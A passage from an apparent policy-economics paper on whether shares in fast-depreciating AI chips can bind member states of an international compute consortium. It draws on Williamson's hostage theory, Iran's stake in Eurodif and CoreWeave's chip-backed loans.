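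One critic of Williamson objects that the holder of a hostage will keep or return it as suits it at the time, whatever it has promised. This is a good reason to have a neutral party hold anything valuable. The objection is weaker when the members expect to buy together again, because a group that cheated one partner would find it harder to attract another.

### When a member keeps its promise

A member that thinks only about its own costs and benefits will keep its promise as long as

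S + B ≥ G + C

where S is its share of the existing equipment, B is what it expects to gain from equipment the consortium has not yet bought, G is what it would gain by breaking away, and C is the contributions it would no longer have to pay. All four are values at the time of the decision. The condition assumes that a member that breaks away loses its share. If the treaty lets it leave with the cash value of its share, S is not a hostage at all.

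For an owner of a plant that will run for 30 years without major replacement, B and C are small, and the decision depends mostly on the share. In an AI consortium, C is large and recurs at every refresh. In the five-member example, each member would pay €2 billion in year 5 and €10 billion in total over the five refreshes. A government already thinking of leaving would have the strongest financial reason to do so just before a payment.

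The benefits of staying could outweigh that saving. If a member expects €2.4 billion of benefit from each set of chips, it gains €0.4 billion at each refresh after paying its contribution, or €2 billion over all five. Most of that gain is years away, so just before the first refresh it is worth about €0.96 billion to a government that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, and €1.3 billion to one that discounts it at 5 per cent. If breaking away were worth €1 billion, the government with the 5 per cent rate would stay and the other would leave, although the old chips would be worthless to both.

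A member's future gain from staying would disappear if the benefit it expected from a set of chips fell by a sixth, from €2.4 billion to €2 billion. The gain would also shrink if the member doubted that its partners would agree to every refresh.

Members may also know roughly when the cooperation will end. Williamson cites a model by the economist Lester Telser in which agreements that rely only on the threat of ending the relationship collapse if the number of dealings is known in advance. Nobody has a reason to behave well in the last dealing, so good behaviour in the one before it earns no reward, and so on back to the start. An AI consortium would do better not to specify in advance which refresh will be its last, whereas the partners in a plant can more easily accept a fixed closing date because their existing share still gives them a reason to cooperate for many years.

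### How long the share is enough

Suppose a member ignores the future and compares only the current value of its share with the €1 billion it could gain by breaking away. Its fifth of €10 billion of chips is worth €2 billion at first. If the chips lose value in a straight line over five years, the share falls by €0.4 billion a year and stops deterring the member after 2.5 years. A fifth of a €10 billion plant that loses value in the same way over 30 years would deter it for 15 years.

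| Time since the first purchase | Member's share of the chips | Other members' share of the chips | Member's share of the plant | Other members' share of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | €2 billion | €8 billion | €2 billion | €8 billion |
| 2.5 years | €1 billion | €4 billion | €1.83 billion | €7.33 billion |
| 5 years, before the refresh | Nothing | Nothing | €1.67 billion | €6.67 billion |
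| 5 years, after the refresh | €2 billion | €8 billion | €1.67 billion | €6.67 billion |

Over 30 years, the chips and the plant would each deter the member for a total of 15 years. Each refresh restores the member's share, so the chips would deter it for the first half of every five-year period. The plant would deter it for the first 15 years and then stop, unless the owners refurbished it. But the plant's owners would have 15 years to build trust or add another safeguard before the first gap in deterrence, while the AI consortium would have only 2.5. The chips would also leave six gaps, each ending just as the member had to decide whether to pay again or, in year 30, whether to continue at all.

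How long the share stays above €1 billion depends on how the chips lose value. Under the sum-of-the-years'-digits method, which charges more of the cost in the early years, the share would fall below €1 billion after about 1.6 years. If the chips followed the curve that Cao and colleagues fitted to second-hand V100s, they would hold their value longer at first, and the share would be enough for about three and a half years. In both cases, the share would become too small before the consortium's first refresh.

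#### Buying some chips every year

The members could narrow the gap by buying €2 billion of chips a year instead of €10 billion every five years. Once the cluster was full, it would contain chips of five different ages. Just after a purchase, they would be worth

2 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 = €6 billion

and a year later, just before the next one, €4 billion. Each member's share would therefore move between €1.2 billion and €0.8 billion. If every member also deposited €0.2 billion, the total would never fall below €1 billion. With a single purchase every five years, the deposit would have to be €1 billion, half of what each member paid for its chips.

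The cluster would take several years to reach that state. After the first purchase, a member's share would be worth only €0.4 billion, falling to €0.32 billion by the end of the year, so the founders would initially need deposits of nearly €0.7 billion each. They could return most of the money as the cluster grew.

Schelling recommends small steps for a different reason. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too, both may hesitate to go first. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and both can see that cheating would end the arrangement. Annual purchases would have a similar effect at the start of an AI consortium, when members know least about one another. Later, members would have four or five years' worth of chips at risk, much more than one instalment. Annual purchases also give members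 many more chances to refuse, as the renewal odds showed.

### When old chips gain value

Used B200s sold for 158 per cent of their launch price in 2026. At that rate, each member's share in the example would have been worth €3.2 billion after a year, compared with €1.6 billion under straight-line depreciation.

A rise like this makes the hostage stronger only if the treaty stops a departing member from taking its share. If a member could sell its share at the market price, the €1.2 billion profit would give it a reason to leave. The gain from breaking away might also rise, because a member that wanted to train its own models or sell computing time would benefit from the same demand that had raised chip prices. If that gain also rose by 58 per cent, the share would still be worth twice as much as the gain, as it was on the day of purchase. New chips would probably cost more too, so a member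 would save more by leaving and not paying for the next set.

Even if resale values only held steady, the share would last much longer as a hostage. If the chips kept their full purchase price for three years and then lost value at a constant rate until they were worth nothing at the end of the fifth, the share would deter the member for four years instead of 2.5. A consortium could perhaps cover the remaining one-year gap with a deposit or by ordering the next chips early.

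A consortium could not safely plan on such prices. A fall of just over two-thirds from 158 per cent of the launch price would reduce the share's value to €1 billion. H100 rents have already fallen by more than half once, and a slump could lower resale prices further. A slump would probably also reduce the benefits members expected from the next set of chips, so the share would be weakest as a hostage when members most wanted to save their money.

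### What a host could seize

A host that seizes the cluster keeps its own share and gains everyone else's, which in the example is €8 billion of new chips. It would give up its future gains from the partnership, worth at most about €1 billion at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. On those figures alone, seizure would be profitable until about seven months before the refresh. While the chips were new, most of the deterrence would have to come from penalties the calculation leaves out, such as trade sanctions and lost alliances.

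With annual purchases, the most the host could seize once the cluster was full would fall from €8 billion to €4.8 billion. But the partners' share would never be worth less than €3.2 billion, so the host would always have something to gain by seizing it. With a single purchase every five years, the host would have much more to gain at first but eventually nothing.

The partners' share of a 30-year plant would still be worth €4 billion after 15 years, but the host might not be able to get much of that value if it seized the plant. An enrichment cascade is hard to move, and its centrifuges have no open market because they are secret and contaminated. The main product is reactor fuel, so the host would need customers for whatever its own reactors could not use. Power companies might refuse to buy from a plant that the host had taken from its partners.

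AI chips have many more uses. A host could train models on them, rent them to companies or send them to another site, and in 2026 it could have sold them quickly at a high price. If it could get full value from seized chips but only a quarter of the value of a seized plant, the chips would be worth more to it for nearly four years out of every five, and the plant would be worth more for the rest.

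The difference could be smaller in practice. The chip maker could withhold software updates and repairs, and the exporting state could punish anyone who bought seized chips. A sale of several hundred thousand chips might also push down the price. Some hosts would value an enrichment plant far more than the market does, because it could make material for weapons. The comparison therefore applies mainly to hosts that want money or computing power rather than a bomb.

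### Why a host may still need its partners

The political economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) how a foreign company can lose bargaining power after it invests. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises the argument. Before a company opens a mine, it can threaten to go elsewhere, so the host government offers generous terms. Afterwards the company cannot move the mine, so the government may raise taxes or seize the business. Local firms may also have learned enough to run it. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original terms go out of date as the host gains power.

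A consortium that buys a 30-year plant resembles the mining company. Its members pay most of the cost up front, and the host can then demand better terms for decades. The host of an AI consortium has the same advantage after each purchase, but must ask its partners for more money within a few years.

Evidence from manufacturing supports the idea that a continuing need for new technology protects investors. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American companies in 49 countries. Bargaining power affected the outcome, but unlike mining and oil companies, manufacturers did not generally lose it over time. Where technology kept changing, the foreign companies lost power very slowly, and some may have gained it. Vernon had also noticed that companies recovered their advantage when an industry's technology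 became more demanding. Kobrin gives the example of oil companies that developed ways to drill in deep water.

Eden and colleagues describe how investors have protected themselves. Oil companies in Canada moved their drilling rigs abroad, cancelled new investments and enlisted the US government to defeat a national energy policy. In Mexico, foreign car makers gained bargaining power as they built ties with local firms, and the promise of more technology kept the government interested in them. Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing. Copper mines do not need new technology every few years, so Kennecott's success suggests that partners in a long-lived plant can also use alliances to make a seizure expensive.

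Canada's case is the closest to a chip refresh, because the companies could refuse to make the next investment. But a consortium could not copy all of it, because the partners would have trouble moving chips out of a building that the host's police controlled. They would have to rely more on withholding the next set of chips.

Frequent replacement always keeps the host dependent on some supplier, but that threat works only if the partners have something the host lacks. The companies Kobrin studied brought money and technology to developing countries, whereas the host of an AI cluster might be the most advanced member. If the United States were the host, as Belfield expects, it would already have the leading chip designers and could probably pay for its own cluster. Its allies could still threaten to withhold equipment or materials that chip makers could not easily buy elsewhere. A European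 host would keep needing American chips whether or not it kept its European partners, so its dependence would give power mainly to the United States.

### Hostages that last longer than the chips

An AI consortium could add hostages that keep their value longer than the chips do, or that become more important as a refresh approaches.

| Hostage | Ordinary members | Host state | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
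| Buildings and power equipment | Would lose their share | Would keep them | Over about 25 years |
| Cash deposit | Would lose it | Would lose it, if a bank abroad held the money | Only through inflation |
| Supply of new chips | Would lose their place in a joint order | Would lose it, if it depends on its partners for chips or money | Matters most just before a refresh |
| Access to new models | Would lose it, unless they had copies | Might keep it, because it has the machines | Within months, unless training continues |
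| Campuses in every member state | Would lose their share of the other campuses | Every member is a host | With the chips, but equally for all |

The buildings could cover part of the gap. One of five equal members would have a €1.3 billion share of the buildings, cooling and power equipment in Juijn and colleagues' cluster. If these lasted 25 years, the share would still be worth €1.04 billion after five years, just enough to deter the member when its first chips were worthless. By year 10 the share would have fallen to €0.78 billion, and the member's total stake would be too small to deter it for a few months before the second refresh. The buildings would not restrain the host, which would keep them after a seizure. A partner that supplied the site with electricity from across the border could cut off the supply, although the host might be able to replace it from its own grid.

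#### Deposits

Money is the simplest hostage that does not wear out or become obsolete. A deposit of €0.2 billion would cost a government about €6 million a year if it borrowed the money at 3 per cent and the account paid no interest. The members would have to increase the deposit from time to time to keep up with inflation and with any rise in what a member could gain by leaving.

The host would need a much larger deposit, €8 billion held abroad, to cancel out the whole gain from seizing new chips. The consortium could return €1.6 billion a year as the chips aged, to keep the deposit equal to what the host could take. At 3 per cent interest, the deposit would still cost up to about €240 million in the first year, and the host would have paid €10 billion in total before the cluster trained anything. A rich government might afford that, but could reasonably refuse to put so much money within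 another state's reach. A smaller deposit would be more realistic if sanctions and the need for new chips provided the rest of the deterrent.

Deposits also bring back the danger of false accusations. The members could name independent arbitrators and define the breaches that would forfeit the money, but no treaty could list every possible misuse of an AI cluster. Williamson adds that the two sides may disagree about how much is at stake, because a supplier can claim to have invested more than it has. The partners would have to agree on how to value the chips, which would be difficult when published prices for one model can differ severalfold. The bank's host state could also freeze the account, so the choice of bank would matter almost as much as the size of the deposit.

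#### Chips and sites

The threat of losing access to new chips works well alongside a share that loses value, because a member most fears losing its place in the next order when its old chips are nearly worthless. Ordering the next set early would strengthen the threat, as long as a member that broke its promise lost both its deposit and its place in the queue. The threat is weakest just after a delivery, and it does not restrain a member that can get the chips on its own or no longer wants them.

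Splitting the cluster among the members would restrain hosts more directly. Suppose five members each hosted a campus with €2 billion of chips and owned a fifth of every campus. A member that seized its own campus would take €1.6 billion of its partners' property but lose its own €1.6 billion share of the other four. If all the chips were the same age, the gain and the loss would stay equal as the chips lost value. The member would have as much equipment as before but no access to the larger cluster. This arrangement therefore needs no durable asset, but each member must depend on the others to about the same degree.

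Juijn and colleagues already allowed for up to five campuses. But it is harder to train one model across distant sites, and the members would have to secure five sites instead of one. A fifth of the chips might also be enough for a member that wanted to train something secretly. It would lose access to the other campuses only if its partners found out.

Williamson describes a related arrangement in which two companies each buy special equipment to supply the other. Both keep their own equipment, so neither can take the other's by provoking a breach, but both would have little use for their equipment if the trade stopped. Members of an AI consortium could specialise in the same way. One might run the main training site while another built a large facility for testing models or running them for all the members. The facilities would have to be hard to use separately, or the member with the training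 site would still have the advantage.

#### Trained models

Partners could cut off a member's access to new models without waiting for the next refresh. That access would be a strong hostage if the member's companies and public services relied on the models. But the member would have to use them on machines its partners controlled, because the partners could not take back a copy once the member had one. The copy would fall behind as better models appeared, so the member would still have some reason to stay if the consortium kept buying chips to train them.

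The host is harder to restrain because it has the machines that run the models. Schelling mentions partners who tear a treasure map in half so that neither can find the treasure alone. The members could similarly encrypt the stored models and divide the key among several governments. A host that seized the building could not use the stored models, but the machines have to decrypt a model to run it, and the host might be able to copy it at that point. The host could also use the chips to train its own model.

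## Two tests of the hostage idea: Iran's share in Eurodif and loans secured on chips

Iran bought a tenth of Eurodif, whose plant ran for 33 years, but cancelled its contracts in the year the plant opened. Banks lend billions of dollars to companies that rent out AI chips, secured on equipment that may be nearly worthless within five years. These cases suggest that a hostage's strength doesn't depend mainly on how long it lasts, since that would have made Iran the safer partner.

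### How Iran came to own a tenth of Eurodif

In June 1974 France signed a nuclear agreement with Iran, then ruled by the shah. France would sell Iran five power reactors, supply enriched uranium, build a research centre and train Iranian scientists, according to Wikipedia's article *Georges-Besse plant*. Iran also took over the 10% stake in Eurodif that Sweden had given up.

Iran held its share through another company, Sofidif. The French atomic energy agency owned 60 per cent of Sofidif and its Iranian counterpart owned 40 per cent. Sofidif owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, so Iran's part was

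0.40 × 0.25 = 10 per cent

This probably gave Iran little control. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, France also owned 28 per cent of Eurodif directly. Adding the share held by Sofidif, in which France had the majority, made 53 per cent. French law governed the plant, and Iran had no power comparable to the veto that the Treaty of Almelo gave each of Urenco's governments.

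Iran's biggest payment was the $1 billion it lent the French agency in 1974 to build the plant, in return for the right to buy a tenth of the output, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. In 1977 it paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment. A tenth of the plant's full capacity would have been about 1.1 million SWU a year, enough for nine or ten large reactors. Iran also took a direct 20 per cent stake in Coredif, a company that would build a second plant if there was enough demand.

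### Cancelled contracts and a twelve-year dispute

The Islamic Revolution came in 1979, just as the plant was starting up. Iran's new leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, at first had no interest in nuclear power. Iran cancelled its agreement with Eurodif and stopped paying. Its order for two reactors from the French company Framatome ended that April, and the parts went into two reactors at Gravelines in northern France, which started up in 1985, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*.

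Iran then claimed its $1 billion back with interest, while the French companies claimed compensation for the cancelled orders beyond the $180 million they already had. The companies asked French courts to freeze the repayments that France owed Iran, so that the money would be there if they won.

Iran argued that a foreign state's property is immune from seizure. The courts considered this argument in several cases, including *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* in April 1982. In 1984 France's highest civil court held that the immunity does not cover money set aside for the commercial business underlying a claim. The companies could therefore try to have Iran's money seized, although the contracts required the main dispute to go to arbitration.

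The governments settled the loan dispute slowly. In November 1986 France repaid $330 million, according to Iran's official news agency, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* reports that Iran's parliament agreed the following May to send the dispute to international arbitration. By late 1989 officials were meeting every month, alternately in Paris and Tehran.

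They settled at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and the French companies got compensation, partly from an export insurer. American consumer prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so the long delay benefited the borrower. If the total includes the 1986 payment, Iran got back only about 60 per cent of what it had lent in real terms.

### Iran never got any uranium

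Arms Control Today and FAS agree that Eurodif never delivered any enriched uranium to Iran, but accounts differ on who refused first. The journalist Bassam Tayara, writing on the news site Akhbarboom, says France rejected Iran's request for its share after the revolution. Arms Control Today puts the French refusal around the time of the 1991 settlement, when Iran had changed its mind and demanded deliveries under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990.

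The court reports support the second account on one point, because they say that the new Iranian government repudiated the agreements. France may also have turned down requests in the 1980s, but Iran's cancellation in 1979 is much better documented. Iran has since cited the episode as proof that it cannot rely on foreign fuel and must enrich its own.

Iran kept its shares. In an April 2007 statement that Tayara reprints, the French foreign ministry said that under the 1991 agreement Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take uranium. It said Sofidif could only take part in the work of Eurodif's supervisory board, collect dividends and pass them on to its own shareholders.

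Even the dividends stopped reaching Iran after the UN Security Council put its atomic energy agency on a sanctions list. From February 2007, any payment to the agency needed permission from the French finance ministry, which did not give it. When a reporter asked whether Iran's dividends for 2006 came to more than €17–18 million, the ministry did not confirm a figure. Tayara, writing after the plant closed in 2012, treats the money as still unpaid and mentions estimates that France might owe tens of billions. Those estimates are hard to believe, since dividends of €18 million a year would take more than 500 years to reach even €10 billion.

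### The violence of the 1980s

Some accounts connect the loan to attacks on France. Bombs killed people in Paris in 1985 and 1986, and militants in Lebanon with ties to Iran held French hostages. Tayara reports that France accused Iran of using terrorism to get its share of Eurodif. But France was also arming Iraq in its war with Iran, and the Paris bombers demanded the release of jailed militants, so the loan may have been one grievance among several. France paid $330 million while its citizens were still captive, which makes a connection plausible but does not prove that the money was the reason for the attacks.

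The murder of Georges Besse is a separate matter. Besse, Eurodif's first chairman, was running the carmaker Renault when he was shot dead in Paris on 17 November 1986. Action Directe, a French far-left group, claimed responsibility, and French courts later convicted several of its members of the murder.

There is no good public evidence that Iran had a role in Besse's murder. Suspicion rests largely on his old job and on timing, since news of the $330 million payment came out within a week of the murder. But MEES, an oil and finance newsletter, had covered the loan agreement on 3 November, two weeks before the shooting, so the murder cannot have produced the agreement. This doesn't rule out every possible Iranian role.

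### Who was hostage to whom

In 1979 France had Iran's loan, its advance payment and its shares, all tied to a plant that would run for another three decades, but Iran still cancelled.

One reason is that Iran stood to lose little of it. France had to repay the loan whether or not Iran bought any uranium, and Iran kept its shares. Under the deterrence condition from the previous section, a share counts as a hostage only if a member would lose it by breaking its promise. Only the $180 million came close to meeting this condition, because the French companies could keep it to offset their losses.

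The other reason is that the fuel had become useless to Iran. Iran had a right to enough fuel for nine or ten reactors, but it had cancelled its French order and abandoned two half-built German reactors. Eurodif's plant had a long life, but Iran's first power reactor did not supply electricity until 2011, nine months before the plant shut.

France's position was stronger. It had the building, the technology and customers at almost 100 reactors, and the partners had already paid for the machines, so the plant could run without Iran. Iran could press for repayment of the debt, and eventually got the money, but this claim didn't help it get uranium out of a plant on French soil.

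The loan worked better as compensation than as a deterrent. The French companies tried to use Iran's money to cover their losses, which fits Williamson's argument for giving a hostage that the holder values. But Iran had not chosen to post the loan as security for its orders, and the companies needed a court ruling before they could treat it as security.

A shorter equipment life would have given each side more bargaining power. If Eurodif had needed new machines in 1984, France would have had to raise more money, and Iran could have offered to pay in return for fuel. But if Iran had still refused to pay, its partners could have diluted its share to almost nothing. The durable plant protected Iran's share for 33 years, but it did not make Iran keep its promises or France supply the uranium.

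### Why lenders want their money back early

A company that borrows to buy equipment can threaten to walk away unless the lender accepts less than it is owed. The lender can respond by taking the equipment. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1994) shows how this limits what a borrower can credibly promise to repay at any date.

Suppose the equipment has one year of use left and will earn €10 million if the borrower runs it. If nobody else would pay anything for it, the two sides need each other, and in Hart and Moore's bargaining game the lender ends up with half, or €5 million. A borrower who owes €8 million can therefore refuse to pay and bargain the debt down to €5 million. If the lender could sell the equipment for €8 million, that threat would fail. In this last year, the most the lender can count on is

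the larger of (sale value) and (half of what the equipment would earn)

As equipment ages, both amounts fall, so the debt has to fall too. Hart and Moore's 1991 draft shows that loans can be repaid later when the equipment is more durable or takes longer to generate returns. Some profitable projects get no loan because the borrower cannot credibly promise to hand over enough of the later earnings.

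The table applies this to $10 billion of chips and a $10 billion plant. Both lose value in a straight line, the chips over five years and the plant over 30. The lender advances $8 billion in each case.

| Years after the loan | Value of the chips | Debt, if the borrower repays $2 billion a year | Debt, if the borrower repays everything at the end of year 4 | Value of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
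| 0 | $10 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $8 billion | $6 billion | $8 billion | $9.7 billion |
| 2 | $6 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 3 | $4 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | $9 billion |
| 4 | $2 billion | Nothing | $8 billion, due now | $8.7 billion |

With yearly repayments, the chips are always worth $2 billion more than the debt. If the borrower pays nothing until the end of the loan, the chips stop covering the debt after the first year, while the plant would cover it for six years. Chips can therefore be good security if the borrower repays fast enough.

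Hart and Moore assume that everybody knows in advance what the equipment will earn and what it will sell for. Nobody knows either figure for AI chips, so lenders also look for a customer who has already promised to pay.

### An $8.5 billion loan

CoreWeave, the chip-rental company, took out one of the largest of these loans on 30 March 2026. According to its filing with the American securities regulator (CoreWeave, 2026), a subsidiary can borrow up to $8.5 billion until June 2027, mainly to buy AI servers for one customer contract. The subsidiary must repay everything by the end of March 2032.

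The floating interest rate is 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. The filing also gives the loan an average life of 3.14 years, which is the average time a dollar of it stays unpaid. If the subsidiary repaid the whole sum on the last day, the average would be close to six years, so the lenders expect to get much of it back well before 2032.

The lenders' security is nearly everything the subsidiary owns, plus all the shares in it. If the subsidiary missed a payment, the lenders could take it over instead of removing its chips, and a new manager could keep renting the chips to the same customer. CoreWeave itself guarantees the debt only if it commits certain "bad acts", so the lenders otherwise depend on the chips and the contract for repayment.

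The contract is probably the more important of the two. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that the customer is Meta and that its contracts are worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the loan. From mid-2027 at the latest, the subsidiary must have at least $1.15 available for every dollar of debt payments due.

CoreWeave's next two loans were backed by weaker contracts and cost more. The May figures come from the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and the August figures from its press release.

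| Loan in 2026 | Amount | Final repayment | Interest above SOFR | Customer contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | March 2032 | 2.25 points | Meta, lasting as long as the debt |
| May | $3.1 billion | November 2031 | 4.5 points | Several, lasting as long as the debt |
| August | $2.6 billion | About five years | 5.5 points | Several, averaging about three years |

For the May loan, the lenders also required a full guarantee from CoreWeave and $1.35 of cash for each dollar of debt payments. The August loan was the company's first of this type to run longer than its customers' contracts, so after about three years repayment will depend on whether those customers renew or CoreWeave finds new ones. On the full $2.6 billion, the higher margin costs about $85 million a year more than the March margin would.

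The three loans also differ in size and in how creditworthy the customers are, so the length of the contracts cannot explain the whole difference in price. But all three were made within five months and finance similar equipment from the same company, so most of the difference must come from what backs the loans besides the chips. CoreWeave presents the August loan as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips, which is fair because investors offered more money than it needed, although they also charged for the risk.

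### Nvidia and the banks disagree

Nvidia would like lenders to rely more on the chips themselves. In August 2026 it lined up half a dozen financial firms, including Blackstone, Apollo and Goldman Sachs, to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure, according to Campbell's *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia's $500 Billion Financing Pitch*. The financing was modelled on aircraft leasing, in which lenders count on being able to place a plane with another airline. In some of the deals, Nvidia would guarantee at most 25 per cent of the value the chips were expected to have left at the end.

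Bankers and fund managers told Reuters they doubted that chips could serve as long-term security, according to Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Three banking sources said each deal might need a guarantee from Nvidia or steady income from a customer with a strong credit rating. Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management called Wall Street "much more conservative" than Nvidia, which says its most specialised chips can earn money for a decade.

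Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, replied later in October that its chips carried the lowest risk of any asset. *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal* (Blake, 2026) reports that he put their productive life at seven to eight years, while most lenders assume four. If $10 billion of chips lose value evenly over eight years, they are still worth $5 billion after four years, but if they last only four years, they are worth nothing by then.

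Both sides have an interest in their answer, since Nvidia sells the chips and the banks want Nvidia to carry the risk. They are also partly talking about different lifetimes. Cloud companies kept some V100s in service for eight years, which fits Huang's figure, but on Cao and colleagues' resale curve the chips were almost worthless by then. An old chip can be poor security for a bank that has to sell it, even if it still earns rent for an owner who has paid for it.

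For now the banks seem to be getting what they want. Sources told Reuters that the next deals, worth tens of billions of dollars, would probably have strong guarantees and contracts. Nvidia also sets conditions. Its $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio applies only once financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

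Lenders have also asked whether they could repossess the chips. In November some of them backed a $43 billion deal in which another company buys Nvidia chips and SpaceX leases them for five years and has to pay whatever happens. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) reports that the lenders still worried SpaceX might send the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them.

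### What a consortium could copy

CoreWeave's subsidiary would lose its chips and its contract if it stopped paying, but Iran kept its Eurodif shares after it stopped paying. This difference mattered more than the thirty-year gap in equipment life. An AI consortium's treaty could likewise require a member to forfeit its share if it broke a specified promise.

Copying the loans themselves would work less well. Suppose the five members in the earlier example borrowed €8 billion of the €10 billion for their chips and repaid it over four years. Ignoring interest, each member would pay €0.4 billion at the start and €0.4 billion a year after that. A member that left after one year would give up chips worth €1.6 billion but escape €1.2 billion of payments, so leaving would cost it only €0.4 billion, compared with €1.6 billion if the members had paid cash. Fast repayment protects a lender because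 the borrower builds up its own stake in the chips, but members who pay cash have that stake from the first day.

Enforcement is the bigger obstacle. Hart and Moore assume that the lender gets the equipment when the borrower defaults, and a court in New York can usually arrange that for chips in Texas. Their 1991 draft distinguishes such loans from loans to governments, and cites a model by Bulow and Rogoff in which a lending country has to retaliate by blocking the borrower's trade. Partners who wanted to recover chips from a host state would need help from the host's own courts and police, so the chips would be practically out of reach.

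The law helps a host more than it helps the host's partners. French companies could ask French judges to freeze money that France owed Iran, but Iran could not send anyone to collect uranium from Tricastin. An ordinary member of an AI consortium would be in a position like Iran's. The host could withhold that member's computing time and dividends at home, while the member would have to find the host's commercial property in other countries and then argue over whether it was immune from seizure.

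Bank loans might restrain a host slightly, because a seizure would then hurt the banks as well. In the example, a host that seized the chips after one year and refused to honour the loan would leave the lenders €6 billion short. They could sue in any country where the host had waived its immunity, and other lenders might charge the host higher interest on its own debt. This would matter to a host that borrows heavily abroad, but a rich one that wanted the chips for military reasons might seize them anyway. Because of this risk, the banks would probably want the host to guarantee the loan before lending.
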